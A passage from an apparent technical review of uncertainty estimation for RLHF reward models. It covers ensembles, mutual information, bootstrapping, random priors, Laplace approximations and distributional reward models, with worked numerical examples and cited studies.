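The same spread in reward gaps can still correspond to very different spreads in probability. If one member puts A ahead by 4 points and another by 8, their probabilities are 0.982 and 0.9997, and the mutual information is about 0.006 nats. If the gaps are −2 and 2, the spread is the same, but the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88 and the mutual information is 0.33 nats.

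Which measure is better depends on its use. Labels can quickly distinguish a gap of −2 from a gap of 2, but they provide little evidence about whether a gap is 4 or 8. In 100 comparisons, about two labels would favour B at a gap of 4, and probably none would at a gap of 8. Probabilities are therefore better for choosing what to label. In reinforcement learning with τ = 1, however, the difference between gaps of 4 and 8 changes the relative odds of the two outputs by a factor of 55, yet it would barely affect a measure based on probabilities.

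### How much can a few members measure?

Most reward-model ensembles have between three and ten members, which is a very small sample for estimating a variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) gives the relative error of the variance estimate as √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, assuming that their rewards are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution. The error is about 71% for five members and 47% for ten, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 members.

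With five members and a true variance of 1, 90% of variance estimates fall between about 0.18 and 2.4. If two outputs have the same true variance, and the members' errors on one are unrelated to their errors on the other, there is a 52% chance that one estimate will be at least twice the other. Averaging over many outputs reduces the error, so five members may be enough to show that legal questions cause more disagreement than cookery questions. They are much less useful for deciding which of two particular answers is more uncertain.

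Small ensembles also cause problems when predictions are close to 0 or 1 and do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Suppose each new member is equally likely to predict 0.05 or 0.95. All five members of an ensemble will agree one time in 16, making the mutual information zero. On average it will be 0.41 nats, compared with 0.49 for an unlimited number of members. Small ensembles therefore tend to understate ignorance, but not noise. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) similarly warns that ensembles of five to ten networks can miss predictions that are plausible but rare.

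### Overconfident and overcautious members

A deeper problem is that the split assumes each member's probability correctly describes the noise, and adding members would not fix this. Suppose outputs A and B are tied, but half the members score A 0.2 points higher and the other half score B 0.2 points higher. Their predicted probabilities that A is preferred are 0.55 and 0.45, and the mutual information is only 0.005 nats. The split correctly attributes nearly all the uncertainty to noise.

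Multiplying every reward by 15 doesn't change which output each member prefers or the average prediction of 0.5, but it moves the individual predictions to 0.95 and 0.05. Mutual information rises to 0.50 nats, so most of the noise looks like ignorance. Comparing the ensemble's average prediction with the labels would not reveal the mistake, because 0.5 is correct. Developers would have to check each member's calibration separately.

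Reward models can memorise individual labels, so this kind of overconfidence is a realistic concern. *RewardUQ* found that making reward models larger brought diminishing returns on its combined score for accuracy and confidence, and attributed this to greater overconfidence in larger models. In image and tabular classification, Wimmer and colleagues found that an ensemble's noise estimate fell considerably when they gave each member more capacity, even though the noise in the data had not changed. Hahami and colleagues recommend improving calibration by training on soft labels that preserve how confident annotators were.

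The opposite error is to count ignorance as noise. De Jong and colleagues note that this may happen when a model is strictly regularised, meaning that its training strongly discourages extreme weights. If every member predicts 0.5 for an unfamiliar comparison because none of them learned anything about it, the formula attributes all the uncertainty to noise.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that more training can make an ensemble's disagreement a worse measure of its ignorance. In Young's example, a hidden coin toss determines whether a label is positive with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and the available data contain no information about the toss. An ensemble that represented this ignorance would have half its members predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, for a mutual information of 0.368 nats. But predicting 0.5 minimizes expected loss, so well-trained networks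 all converge on it. In ensembles of eight small networks, mutual information fell from 0.231 nats after ten training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, although the true ignorance never changed.

That proof covers networks that learn the best prediction across many possible versions of a problem. A reward model usually trains on one fixed dataset, which many different solutions may fit. Young shows that, for linear models in that situation, the size of the disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights, so it can be too large or too small. The ensemble doesn't automatically have the right amount of disagreement in either case.

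### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Mutual information would still be a contested measure of ignorance even if a very large ensemble had perfectly calibrated members. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, describes the entropy split as standard practice but acknowledges the criticism.

Wimmer and colleagues begin with a learner that has seen no data and gives equal weight to every probability from 0 to 1. They argue that a measure of ignorance should be at its maximum here, but the entropy split, which measures ignorance by mutual information, gives only 0.19 nats of ignorance and 0.50 of noise. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats when the learner puts half its weight on a probability of 0 and half on 1. Under either probability, all annotators make the same choice, so the only uncertainty is which choice that is. Wimmer and colleagues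 conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than lack of knowledge.

They accept that the mathematics is correct. The figure of 0.19 nats is how much more predictable the next label would become, on average, if the learner found out the true probability. The gain is modest because many of the possible probabilities are close to 0.5, where the label is hard to predict even if the probability is known. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) argues more generally that uncertainty measures should follow from the chosen model and loss, not from a list of properties that seem desirable. On this view, someone who dislikes the answer should ask whether the loss suits the task.

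This reply seems convincing for active learning, where disagreement between members is useful because a label can resolve it. It is less convincing for a warning system. An ensemble with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1 would get less than a third of the maximum ignorance score, even though its members do not agree on an answer. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) agrees with the critics on this point and argues that a measure of ignorance should describe the distribution of plausible probabilities, not the averaged prediction.

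Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when the predictions shift without spreading out. Members that predict 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020 nats, while members that predict 0.79 and 0.99 have 0.062, although the variance is 0.01 in both cases. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) explains the difference with an approximation. Each label contributes the variance of its predicted probability divided by twice its average probability, so the same variance counts for more when one label is rare. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict labels, since a 1% chance of an upset and a 21% chance are very different forecasts. But ranking comparisons by mutual information favours disagreement about pairs where one response is strongly expected to win.

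*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes a different criticism, that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, though people often read it as the actual amount. For a coin of unknown bias, the estimate before any tosses is 0.19 nats. If the coin always lands heads, unlimited tosses will remove all 0.693 nats of uncertainty, and if it is fair, they will remove none. The estimate is right on average over all possible coins, but can be badly wrong for a particular coin. The paper still found that mutual information beat total entropy for choosing data in active learning, even in settings where total entropy better estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty. This is probably because mutual information tracks how much the model will learn from the next label, which matters more when labels arrive a few at a time.

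The noise term has the same weakness, because ignorance affects it too. A learner with no data cannot know whether labels are noisy, yet the formula gives it a noise estimate of 0.50 nats. Wimmer and colleagues tested this with ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using between 1% and 100% of the training data. The noise in the photographs stayed the same, but the noise estimate started high and fell as the amount of data grew, so with little data the noise term evidently included some ignorance. When they blurred the images instead, the noise estimate rose and the ignorance estimate stayed very low, even as accuracy collapsed.

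A larger comparison suggests that the noise and ignorance terms often carry much the same information. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy split to twelve methods, including ensembles, on the image dataset ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method and reached 0.99 for some. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also less common in the training data. But Mucsányi and colleagues put that part at no more than 0.45 for a related split, and a pair of estimates from two different methods had a correlation of only 0.15. Much of the overlap therefore comes from the formulas and the models. Preference data may behave differently from images, but the result is a reason not to assume that a reward-model ensemble separates the two terms well.

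Alamri and colleagues show that the split also leaves out the mismatch between the model and reality. They divide a model's expected loss into average entropy, disagreement between members, and this mismatch. Developers can calculate entropy and disagreement for any input from the members' predictions alone, but calculating the mismatch generally requires knowing the true probabilities. If all members share a mistake, entropy and disagreement can both be small while the mismatch is large.

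Even with a perfect estimate of mutual information, developers would not know which data to collect. Young proves that mutual information cannot always match the uncertainty that more training data would remove, which is the usual definition of ignorance. Suppose annotators have compared only short answers, and those comparisons don't indicate how people feel about long ones. A well-built ensemble should be uncertain about long answers. That uncertainty is ignorance because a few comparisons of long answers would reduce it, even though another million comparisons of short answers would not.

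## What do random seeds, bootstrapping and priors each capture?

The members of an ensemble disagree only if they were trained differently. Developers can vary the random seed, the labels each member is trained on, or the assumptions each member starts with. These produce disagreement for different reasons, and some of that disagreement does not depend on the number of labels.

### Random seeds

The seed controls whatever is random in training. For a reward model, that usually means the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the comparisons. Every member is trained on the same labels, so they all share any noise in those labels. Suppose annotators are equally likely to choose either of two outputs, A and B, but 7 of the 10 who compared them chose A. (The chance of at least 7 choosing A is 17%.) Every member is then trained on the same 7–3 split, and if they all predict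 0.7, their agreement is no evidence that 0.7 is right.

Random seeds produce no disagreement if the model is simple enough. With a frozen language model, a linear output layer and a penalty on large weights, the loss has a single minimum, which every ensemble member reaches from any starting point. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear regression and treats it as a failed sanity check. The same happens with preferences. If A wins the only comparison and the penalty on the reward gap Δ is Δ²/2, the total loss −ln σ(Δ) + Δ²/2 is smallest at Δ ≈ 0.40. After this one label, every member gives A a 0.60 probability of being preferred, however many members there are.

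The loss of a deep network has many minima, so different seeds can reach different solutions, and their disagreement contains information about what the labels don't determine. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for simulated control tasks and found that different seeds were enough to produce diverse reward functions. But the disagreement also depends on the length of training and the scale of the starting weights, as Young's examples showed. In language reward models, the ensemble members also share a pretrained network, so there is less for the seed to vary.

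### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping trains each member on its own random resample of the labels. Statisticians use it to estimate how much a result would change if they had collected a different sample. With 7 votes for A and 3 for B, a resample consists of ten draws from those ten votes, with replacement. One member might see 8 votes for A and another might see 6. The standard deviation of their estimates of p, the probability that an annotator prefers A, is

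√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/10) ≈ 0.145,

where n is the number of labels. This is the usual standard error of a proportion. The standard error of the reward gap Δ is approximately 1/√(np(1 − p)), or 0.69.

If 700 of 1,000 annotators choose A, the two standard errors fall to 0.0145 and 0.069, while the entropy of the next label stays at 0.61 nats. A hundred times as many labels therefore cut the disagreement between ensemble members by a factor of ten and leave the noise estimate unchanged, as should happen when the two kinds of uncertainty are separated correctly.

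Mutual information works even better in this example. It is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), and here that variance is p(1 − p)/n, so p cancels, leaving 1/(2n). This is 0.05 nats after 10 labels and 0.0005 after 1,000, whether annotators split 70–30 or 95–5. A near-tie therefore has about the same mutual information as a clear win with the same number of labels. Jain and Bates (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. If the model is correct and has a single best set of weights, the mutual information from bootstrapped members approaches the exact Bayesian value as the dataset grows.

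Many implementations skip the resampling and give each label a weight of 0 or 2 with equal chance. In an ordinary resample of a large dataset, the number of times each label appears has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1. Weights of 0 or 2 have the same mean and variance, and with plenty of labels the spread of the fitted result depends almost entirely on those two quantities. Gleave and Irving drew these weights in the first epoch and reused them in later ones. Fresh weights in every epoch would eventually train every member on every label, removing the differences in training data that bootstrapping is meant to create.

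The imitation is less accurate when there are few labels. With a 7–3 split, one member in eight would lose all three votes for B, and without a penalty its gap would grow towards infinity. An ordinary resample loses all three votes about 3% of the time. Jain and Bates use weights that vary continuously and are never zero. They expect these to suit neural networks better because each member still trains on the whole training set.

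### When all the labels agree

Bootstrapping fails to capture uncertainty when a comparison has only one label. If a single annotator compared two outputs and chose A, then A wins 100% of the time in every resample that contains the label. Without a regularization penalty, every ensemble member trained on that label will move towards a probability of 1. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would estimate the probability as 2/3, with a standard deviation of 0.24. After ten votes out of ten for A, the Bayesian estimate would rise to 11/12, still short of the 1 that the bootstrapped members approach after a single vote.

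*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the same problem with 11 points on a line. The target value is 5 at the rightmost point and 0 at the other ten. The members of a seed-only ensemble barely disagreed, even far from the data. Bootstrapped members disagreed widely to the right, because some resamples included the rightmost point and others did not. To the left, they all predicted 0, however far from the nearest point, because every target on that side was 0.

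Reward models are often in this position because many preference datasets have only one label per pair, and filters like the one in HelpSteer2 keep only pairs whose annotators agreed. Training on one pair also changes a network's predictions on similar pairs, so resampling has some effect if those pairs received conflicting labels. But if the longer answer won all twelve comparisons on a rare topic, no resample can include a case on that topic where the shorter answer won.

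### Random priors

A prior is the set of assumptions built into a model before it is trained on any labels. An ensemble can represent uncertainty by giving each member a different random prior. Where there are enough labels, they override these priors.

One method, anchoring, penalises the distance of Δ from a random value g instead of from zero, with a different g for each member. Suppose three members have anchors of −1, 0 and 1, and the penalty is (Δ − g)²/2. Before any labels they predict 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. After one vote for A they predict 0.40, 0.60 and 0.77, and after ten votes out of ten, 0.78, 0.84 and 0.89. The disagreement shrinks gradually even though the labels never conflict. *RewardUQ* anchors each small head's weights to their own random starting values and trains all the heads on the same labels.

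The other method, which Osband and colleagues introduced, is the randomised prior function. Member k's reward for an output x is

r_k(x) = f_k(x) + β g_k(x),

where f_k is a network that trains as usual, g_k is a second network that keeps its random starting weights, and β sets the size of its contribution. Where there are labels, f_k learns to compensate for g_k. Elsewhere nothing forces it to, so the members keep different predictions.

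Osband and colleagues prove that anchoring weights and adding prior functions are equivalent for linear models with Gaussian noise. If each member also trains on its own randomly perturbed targets, either method produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior (the distribution of plausible weights given the data). In deep networks, adding prior functions worked much better. In one test, on grids with up to 60 rows, an agent earns a reward only if it moves right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. Bootstrapped ensembles learned the largest grids with prior functions, but not with anchored weights or no prior. They suggest that anchoring a huge number of weights gives little control over the outputs. This concern is smaller for the linear heads on many reward models, where the equivalence roughly applies.

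Priors and bootstrapping matter at different stages. The table gives the approximate standard deviation of Δ across many ensemble members, each minimising the Bradley-Terry loss plus (Δ − g)²/2. In the first two rows g is zero, and in the next two it is a random draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last row gives the standard deviation of the Bayesian posterior with that same Gaussian as the prior on Δ.

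| What differs between members | 1 of 1 for A | 7 of 10 for A | 700 of 1,000 for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled labels | 0 | 0.45 | 0.069 |
| Random anchors | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.0047 |
| Anchors and resampled labels | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.069 |
| Bayesian answer | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.069 |

(The 0.45 is lower than the earlier 0.69 because the penalty pulls every member towards zero.)

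The anchors produce all the disagreement when there is only one label, but by 1,000 labels nearly all of it comes from resampling. An anchor's effect shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, while sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number, so an ensemble with anchors alone becomes far too confident about well-covered pairs. Making the anchors about twice as variable would correct the middle column, but correcting the right-hand column would mean making them almost 15 times as variable.

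Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear regression. Random priors alone can't match the Bayesian answer if the data are much more informative about some weights than about others, but priors combined with the right amount of random variation in the targets match it exactly. Preference data are probably uneven in this way, since some topics have thousands of comparisons and others only a few.

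The left-hand column depends heavily on how widely the developer chose to spread the anchors. Doubling the spread would about double the disagreement on a pair with no labels, whatever people prefer. Osband and colleagues found that agents with a small β stopped exploring too early, while the effect of a large β took longer to wear off. They could tune β by measuring how well the agents did, but a developer deciding how far to trust a reward model on unfamiliar outputs has no such score for those outputs.

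### Calculating the uncertainty directly

With a linear head, developers can calculate the spread instead of training members. The language model turns each output into an embedding z, a list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The Laplace approximation finds the best weights and then measures how steeply the loss rises around them. Where it rises slowly, many other weights would fit the labels almost as well. As *RewardUQ* presents it, the calculation uses the matrix

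H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over the training comparisons, d is the difference between the two outputs' embeddings, p is the predicted preference probability, and λ sets the strength of a Gaussian prior on the weights. The uncertainty in the reward of an output is then

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

This uncertainty is large if z points in a direction that few comparisons have covered. Replacing z with the difference between the two embeddings gives the uncertainty in a reward gap. If every comparison has the same d of length 1 and λ = 1, the formula gives essentially the last row of the table. The formula has no random error from using only a few ensemble members, but it covers only uncertainty about the final layer.

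The factor p(1 − p) gives less weight to comparisons with a large reward gap, because their labels provide little information about the gap's exact size. It is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. But p changes as the model learns, so developers have to recalculate H after each update. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting the factor, which lets developers add new comparisons to H one by one.

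Omitting the factor p(1 − p) makes H larger and u too small. If all comparisons were near-ties, u would be about half what it should be, and developers could correct this by doubling u. The correction is harder when the noise varies, because the size of the error depends on p. After 100 comparisons with λ = 1, the standard deviation of the gap should be about 0.20 if p is 0.5 and 0.71 if p is 0.99, but without the factor it is 0.10 in both cases.

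Without the factor, H also doesn't depend on the labels. Shuffling every label would leave u unchanged, so this method would pass the label-shuffling test perfectly, but only because it cannot respond to noise, and it would miss the uncertainty that noise should cause. Even so, this version had the highest score for accuracy and confidence in most of *RewardUQ*'s settings, though an ensemble of small heads scored higher when the training data came from UltraFeedback.

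### How much ignorance should noise cause?

Some extra disagreement on noisy comparisons is legitimate, and the effect of random flips is easy to calculate. If labels flip at a constant rate ε, a label favours A with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), so a small change in Δ moves this probability only (1 − 2ε) times as far as it would without flips. Near a tie, the random variation in the labels is about the same either way. The information per label is the square of the first effect divided by the variance of the labels, so flips multiply it by

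(1 − 2ε)².

At a flip rate of 10%, developers need about 1.6 times as many labels to get the same precision as with clean labels. At 25% they need four times as many, and at 40%, 25 times as many. Flips increase the number of labels needed even more when one output is clearly better, because clean labels for such pairs are very consistent. For a reward gap of 3, developers need almost 18 times as many labels at a flip rate of 25%.

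Label noise won't necessarily increase disagreement in a bootstrapped Bradley-Terry ensemble. Suppose response A's true reward is 0.4 higher than response B's, and there are 100 labels comparing them. Without flips, the members' estimates of the gap centre on about 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 25% flips, they centre on about 0.2 with the same standard deviation. The flips halve the evidence that A is better, but only the average changes. If developers know the flip rate and include it in the loss, the estimates centre on 0.4 again and the standard deviation doubles to about 0.4.

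Mutual information doesn't show the loss either. It stays near 1/(2n) because it measures ignorance about the next label, which may be flipped too. To measure ignorance about the unflipped preference, a developer has to model the flips.

### Does bootstrapping help in practice?

The members of the deep ensembles that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017 differed only in starting weights and data order. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, found that adding bootstrapping brought no benefit over simpler baselines. The result was the same after they adjusted for the usual explanation, which is that a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples in the original set. They questioned whether varying the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning.

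Dwaracherla and colleagues object that these experiments used small ensembles on problems with little label noise, and scored one prediction at a time. Such scores can miss the difference between noise and ignorance. A single toss, for example, cannot separate a fair coin from one that always lands the same way up, if nobody knows which way. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two tosses instead, which always match for the second coin but match only half the time for the fair one. A test therefore has to score joint predictions, meaning the probabilities of several outcomes together. With preferences, it could score the predicted probability that two annotators will make the same choice.

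The Neural Testbed compares single networks and ensembles on artificial classification problems, where random neural networks determine the true label probabilities. For single predictions, the average error was 0.129 for one network, 0.128 for a seed-only ensemble and 0.129 for an ensemble with randomised prior functions. For joint predictions of ten labels, the errors were 1.367, 1.356 and 1.015 respectively. Seeds alone gave almost no improvement over a single network. The ensembles with priors could also use bootstrapping, whose form the researchers tuned, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the priors. Methods with lower joint prediction error also chose better between uncertain options in a separate task, but single-prediction error was not related to performance on that task.

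Epistemic neural networks are designed to provide the benefits of a large ensemble with one network. The network takes a random index as an extra input, and each value of the index gives a different set of predictions, like a different ensemble member. An ordinary ensemble is the special case in which the index is the member's number. A version called the epinet adds a small network that uses the index to adjust the main network's predictions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) found that the epinet matched large ensembles on the testbed's joint predictions with orders of magnitude less compute.

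Dwaracherla and colleagues compared seeds, priors and bootstrapping more directly. On the standard testbed problems, prior functions greatly improved joint predictions. Bootstrapping added nothing if the researchers tuned the priors for each problem, but it helped when they used one setting for all problems. It also helped when the noise was uneven. After they flipped 25% of the labels in one of two classes, bootstrapped ensembles with priors made better joint predictions than ensembles with priors alone, although single predictions didn't improve significantly.

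Dwaracherla and colleagues then repeated the test on CIFAR-10 photographs, giving wrong labels to 25% of the images in five of the ten classes. Prior functions no longer helped much, but mild bootstrapping did. This is relevant to preference data, where some pairs are near-ties and others are obvious. The mildest version, which kept each label with probability 0.9, worked best. Its weights have a variance of 0.11 instead of 1, so the variation it adds is only about a third of the real sampling error. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, weights of 0 or 2 made even the single predictions worse. They suspect that ten members were too few. Small ensembles may therefore face a trade-off between accurate members and the right amount of disagreement.

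Jain and Bates measured how much of a bootstrapped ensemble's disagreement comes from seeds. They trained models with several seeds on each of several resamples, using three image datasets and one of news articles. The part due to resampling was 0.21 to 0.55 times the part due to seeds. Ordinary seed-only ensembles produced estimates 83% to 94% as large as the seed part and ranked inputs in much the same order. They conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

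The conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because their proof assumes a single best set of weights. Under that assumption, the seed would make no difference, and all of the correct uncertainty would come from resampling. In their experiments, most of the uncertainty came from seeds, so the proof doesn't show that the seeds' share is the right size. They also suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than collecting more data would. If so, part of the disagreement comes from random variation in training, which averaging can remove, rather than from a lack of labels.

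Making each member a Bayesian neural network doesn't reliably help either. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* compared ordinary deep ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian neural networks. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones consistently did better on data like the training set. A prior should matter least on such data, because the labels already determine most of the predictions.

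There is less evidence on language reward models. Coste and colleagues varied only the seed in their ensembles, and Gleave and Irving found no significant gain from bootstrapping. Bootstrapping should help most when noise varies widely between pairs, as it did in Gleave and Irving's summary comparisons. But they started every ensemble member from the same pretrained model, and they suspect that this left the ensemble with too little diversity.

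## What models or data can tell a noisy comparison from an unfamiliar one?

An ensemble's disagreement depends heavily on how its developers made the members differ, so some researchers have looked for other ways to tell noisy comparisons from unfamiliar ones. One is to train a reward model to predict a distribution of rewards for each output, which should be wide where people's judgements vary. Another is to collect more than one label for the same comparison.

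### Reward models that predict a distribution

Ratings are the easiest labels to learn a distribution from. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained models with 8 billion parameters on the HelpSteer2 ratings, which score each response on qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. For each quality, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. Training makes the observed rating R as probable as possible under a Gaussian distribution, which amounts to minimising

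ln s + (R − μ)²/(2s²).

If similar responses receive ratings of 1 and 3 equally often, the best fit is μ = 2 and s = 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the qualities, and the noise estimate is the sum of their variances.

The ensemble version has three of these models, each trained with a different seed, final-layer initialization and batches of data. It measures epistemic uncertainty as the largest gap between any two members' rewards. This works better with ratings than with Bradley-Terry rewards because a rating scale has a fixed zero, so the members can't differ by arbitrary constants.

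Predicting a distribution did little for accuracy. Lou and colleagues tested their models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. One of their starting models scored 84.4 before training on HelpSteer2. Training it on the ratings with an ordinary output layer raised the score to 88.3, while the Gaussian version reached 87.6. A third version, which draws a random reward from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating, scored 89.9.

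However, they used the Gaussian version whenever they needed uncertainty estimates. The third version is unsuitable for this because its loss, averaged over the random draws, is (μ − R)² + s², which is smallest when s = 0, no matter how noisy the ratings are.

Most preference datasets contain comparisons instead of ratings. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to train on ordinary comparisons by adding Gaussian noise to the Bradley-Terry model. Their model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response's reward. The difference between the rewards of A and B then has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B². The predicted probability that A is preferred is the average of the logistic function over that distribution, which the model estimates from random samples.

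A spread of 1 means little if rewards typically differ by 100, so Sun, Cheng and colleagues do not use s itself as the measure of uncertainty. They use the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of many other responses. The overlap of two distributions is

√(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²))),

which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart.

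A response with a mean reward far above all the others overlaps with almost none of them, so this score treats it as certain even if the model has badly overrated it. The score also compares responses to different prompts, although training on comparisons doesn't determine the overall level of rewards for each prompt.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already trained reward distributions on comparisons, but for a different purpose. They wanted to detect hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was. In one version of their model, each reward is Gaussian and the probability that A wins is

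Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The other version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced reward values. They say explicitly that the spread does not represent uncertainty from limited data, and that it may remain even with unlimited labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The models' input did not include the criterion. To measure the effect of this hidden context, the researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in rewards that the text explains. It is the variance of the means divided by the sum of that variance and the average predicted variance. With the Gaussian version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined.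 With the other version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively.

Both versions therefore detected hidden context in the combined data, but their estimates of its extent differed. On the same helpfulness comparisons, one attributed 11% of the variation to hidden context and the other 37%. The estimate evidently depends on the shape of distribution that the developer assumes.

### Can comparisons determine the spread?

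Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B. If the rewards are fixed numbers, this corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 under the Bradley-Terry model. If the gap has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2, the logistic curve is flatter, so a mean gap of 0.405 gives a preference of only 56%, and reaching 60% requires a mean gap of about 0.67. More labels for this pair would make the 60% estimate more precise, but both explanations would still fit.

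Comparing more outputs barely helps if all of them are equally noisy. If each output in a series beats the next 60% of the time, then for two outputs that are two steps apart, the model with fixed rewards predicts a 69.2% preference for the better one and the noisy model predicts 69.4%. Developers would need several hundred thousand labels to detect that difference reliably. The predictions differ more at ten steps, where the worse output should win 1.7% of the time with fixed rewards and 0.8% with noisy ones. But annotators pressing the wrong button in even 1% of comparisons would hide this difference.

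Comparisons are much more informative when some outputs are noisier than others. Suppose output A has a fixed reward of 0, while output B's reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Annotators comparing A with B are equally likely to choose either. They then compare each with a poor output, whose reward is fixed at −2, and a good one, fixed at 2. A beats the poor output 88% of the time and the good one 12% of the time, while B beats them 72% and 28% of the time.

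B's results depend less on its opponent than A's do. A's results imply a reward gap of 4 between the good output and the poor one, but B's imply only about 1.9, so fixed rewards cannot fit both. A model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each output can fit both by giving B a wide distribution. In practice, each output usually appears in only one comparison, so the model has to learn which kinds of text behave like B.

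Even then, the comparisons show that B's results are less predictable, but not why. Annotators may differ in how much they like B, or they may have skimmed it because it was long, as in Xing's model of limited attention. Either would move B's results towards 50%.

### Divided populations

Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government grants for low-income students.

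Suppose a chatbot can include a piece of information that 80% of users find a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, and that is worth 10 to the other 20%. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. If it were worth only 1 to the minority, the average would be −0.6 and the chatbot should leave it out. If users always choose the answer they prefer, they choose the one with the information in 20% of comparisons in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank outputs by their average value when the differences between users are hidden.

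They also prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model instead learns to rank outputs by their average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores candidates by their positions on voters' ballots. The Borda count doesn't account for how much a minority would gain, and voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

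An ensemble would give no warning in the Pell Grant example, because with enough labels every member would correctly predict that 20% of users prefer the answer with the information.

### Is the learned spread noise or ignorance?

Researchers describe the learned spread in different ways. Lou and colleagues call it aleatoric, and *RewardUQ* also classifies models that predict a mean and a variance as aleatoric. Sun, Cheng and colleagues say their overlap score detects both noise and ignorance.

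Experiments by Lou and colleagues suggest that the variance each reward model predicts reflects both noise and unfamiliarity. To simulate unfamiliar data, they used numerical calculations, on which language models tend to do badly. The ensemble members disagreed more on these calculations than on familiar data, as they should. But the variance predicted by each model was also much larger, although calculations have definite answers and people should rarely disagree about them.

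Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested noise by reversing a growing share of the training labels. Their uncertainty score rose to above 0.5 when about half the labels were reversed, then fell as the model became confident in the opposite preferences. They tested unfamiliarity with data on mathematics and law, and with data in Chinese and Japanese. The score was 0.031 on familiar chat data and between 0.046 and 0.065 on the unfamiliar sets, an increase of 48% to 110%. A high score could therefore come from noisy labels or unfamiliar data, and heavy label noise raised the score far more than unfamiliar data did.

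Reversed labels may increase the overlap between two reward distributions partly by shrinking the gap between their means, rather than by changing the learned spread. If the gap falls from 2.2 to 1.2 and both distributions keep a standard deviation of 1, their overlap rises from 0.55 to 0.84.

A reward model trained with one label per item cannot separate disagreement between annotators from differences between answers that it has failed to learn. Suppose annotators split evenly between ratings of 1 and 3 for every answer about poetry. For maritime insurance, half the answers are correct, and every annotator rates correct answers 3 and wrong ones 1, but the model can't tell which answers are correct. The best fit for both subjects is mean μ = 2 and standard deviation s = 1. For poetry, s measures annotator disagreement, while for maritime insurance it measures the model's ignorance.

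The loss also does not directly constrain s for text unlike anything in the training data. The network's output there is an extrapolation and need not be large.

Lou and colleagues also found that accuracy on 2,000 held-out prompts was higher when they kept only the responses with low uncertainty. This is useful for filtering, but it doesn't show what the spread measures, because a reward model should be less accurate both on comparisons where people disagree and on subjects it doesn't understand.

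### What a second label adds

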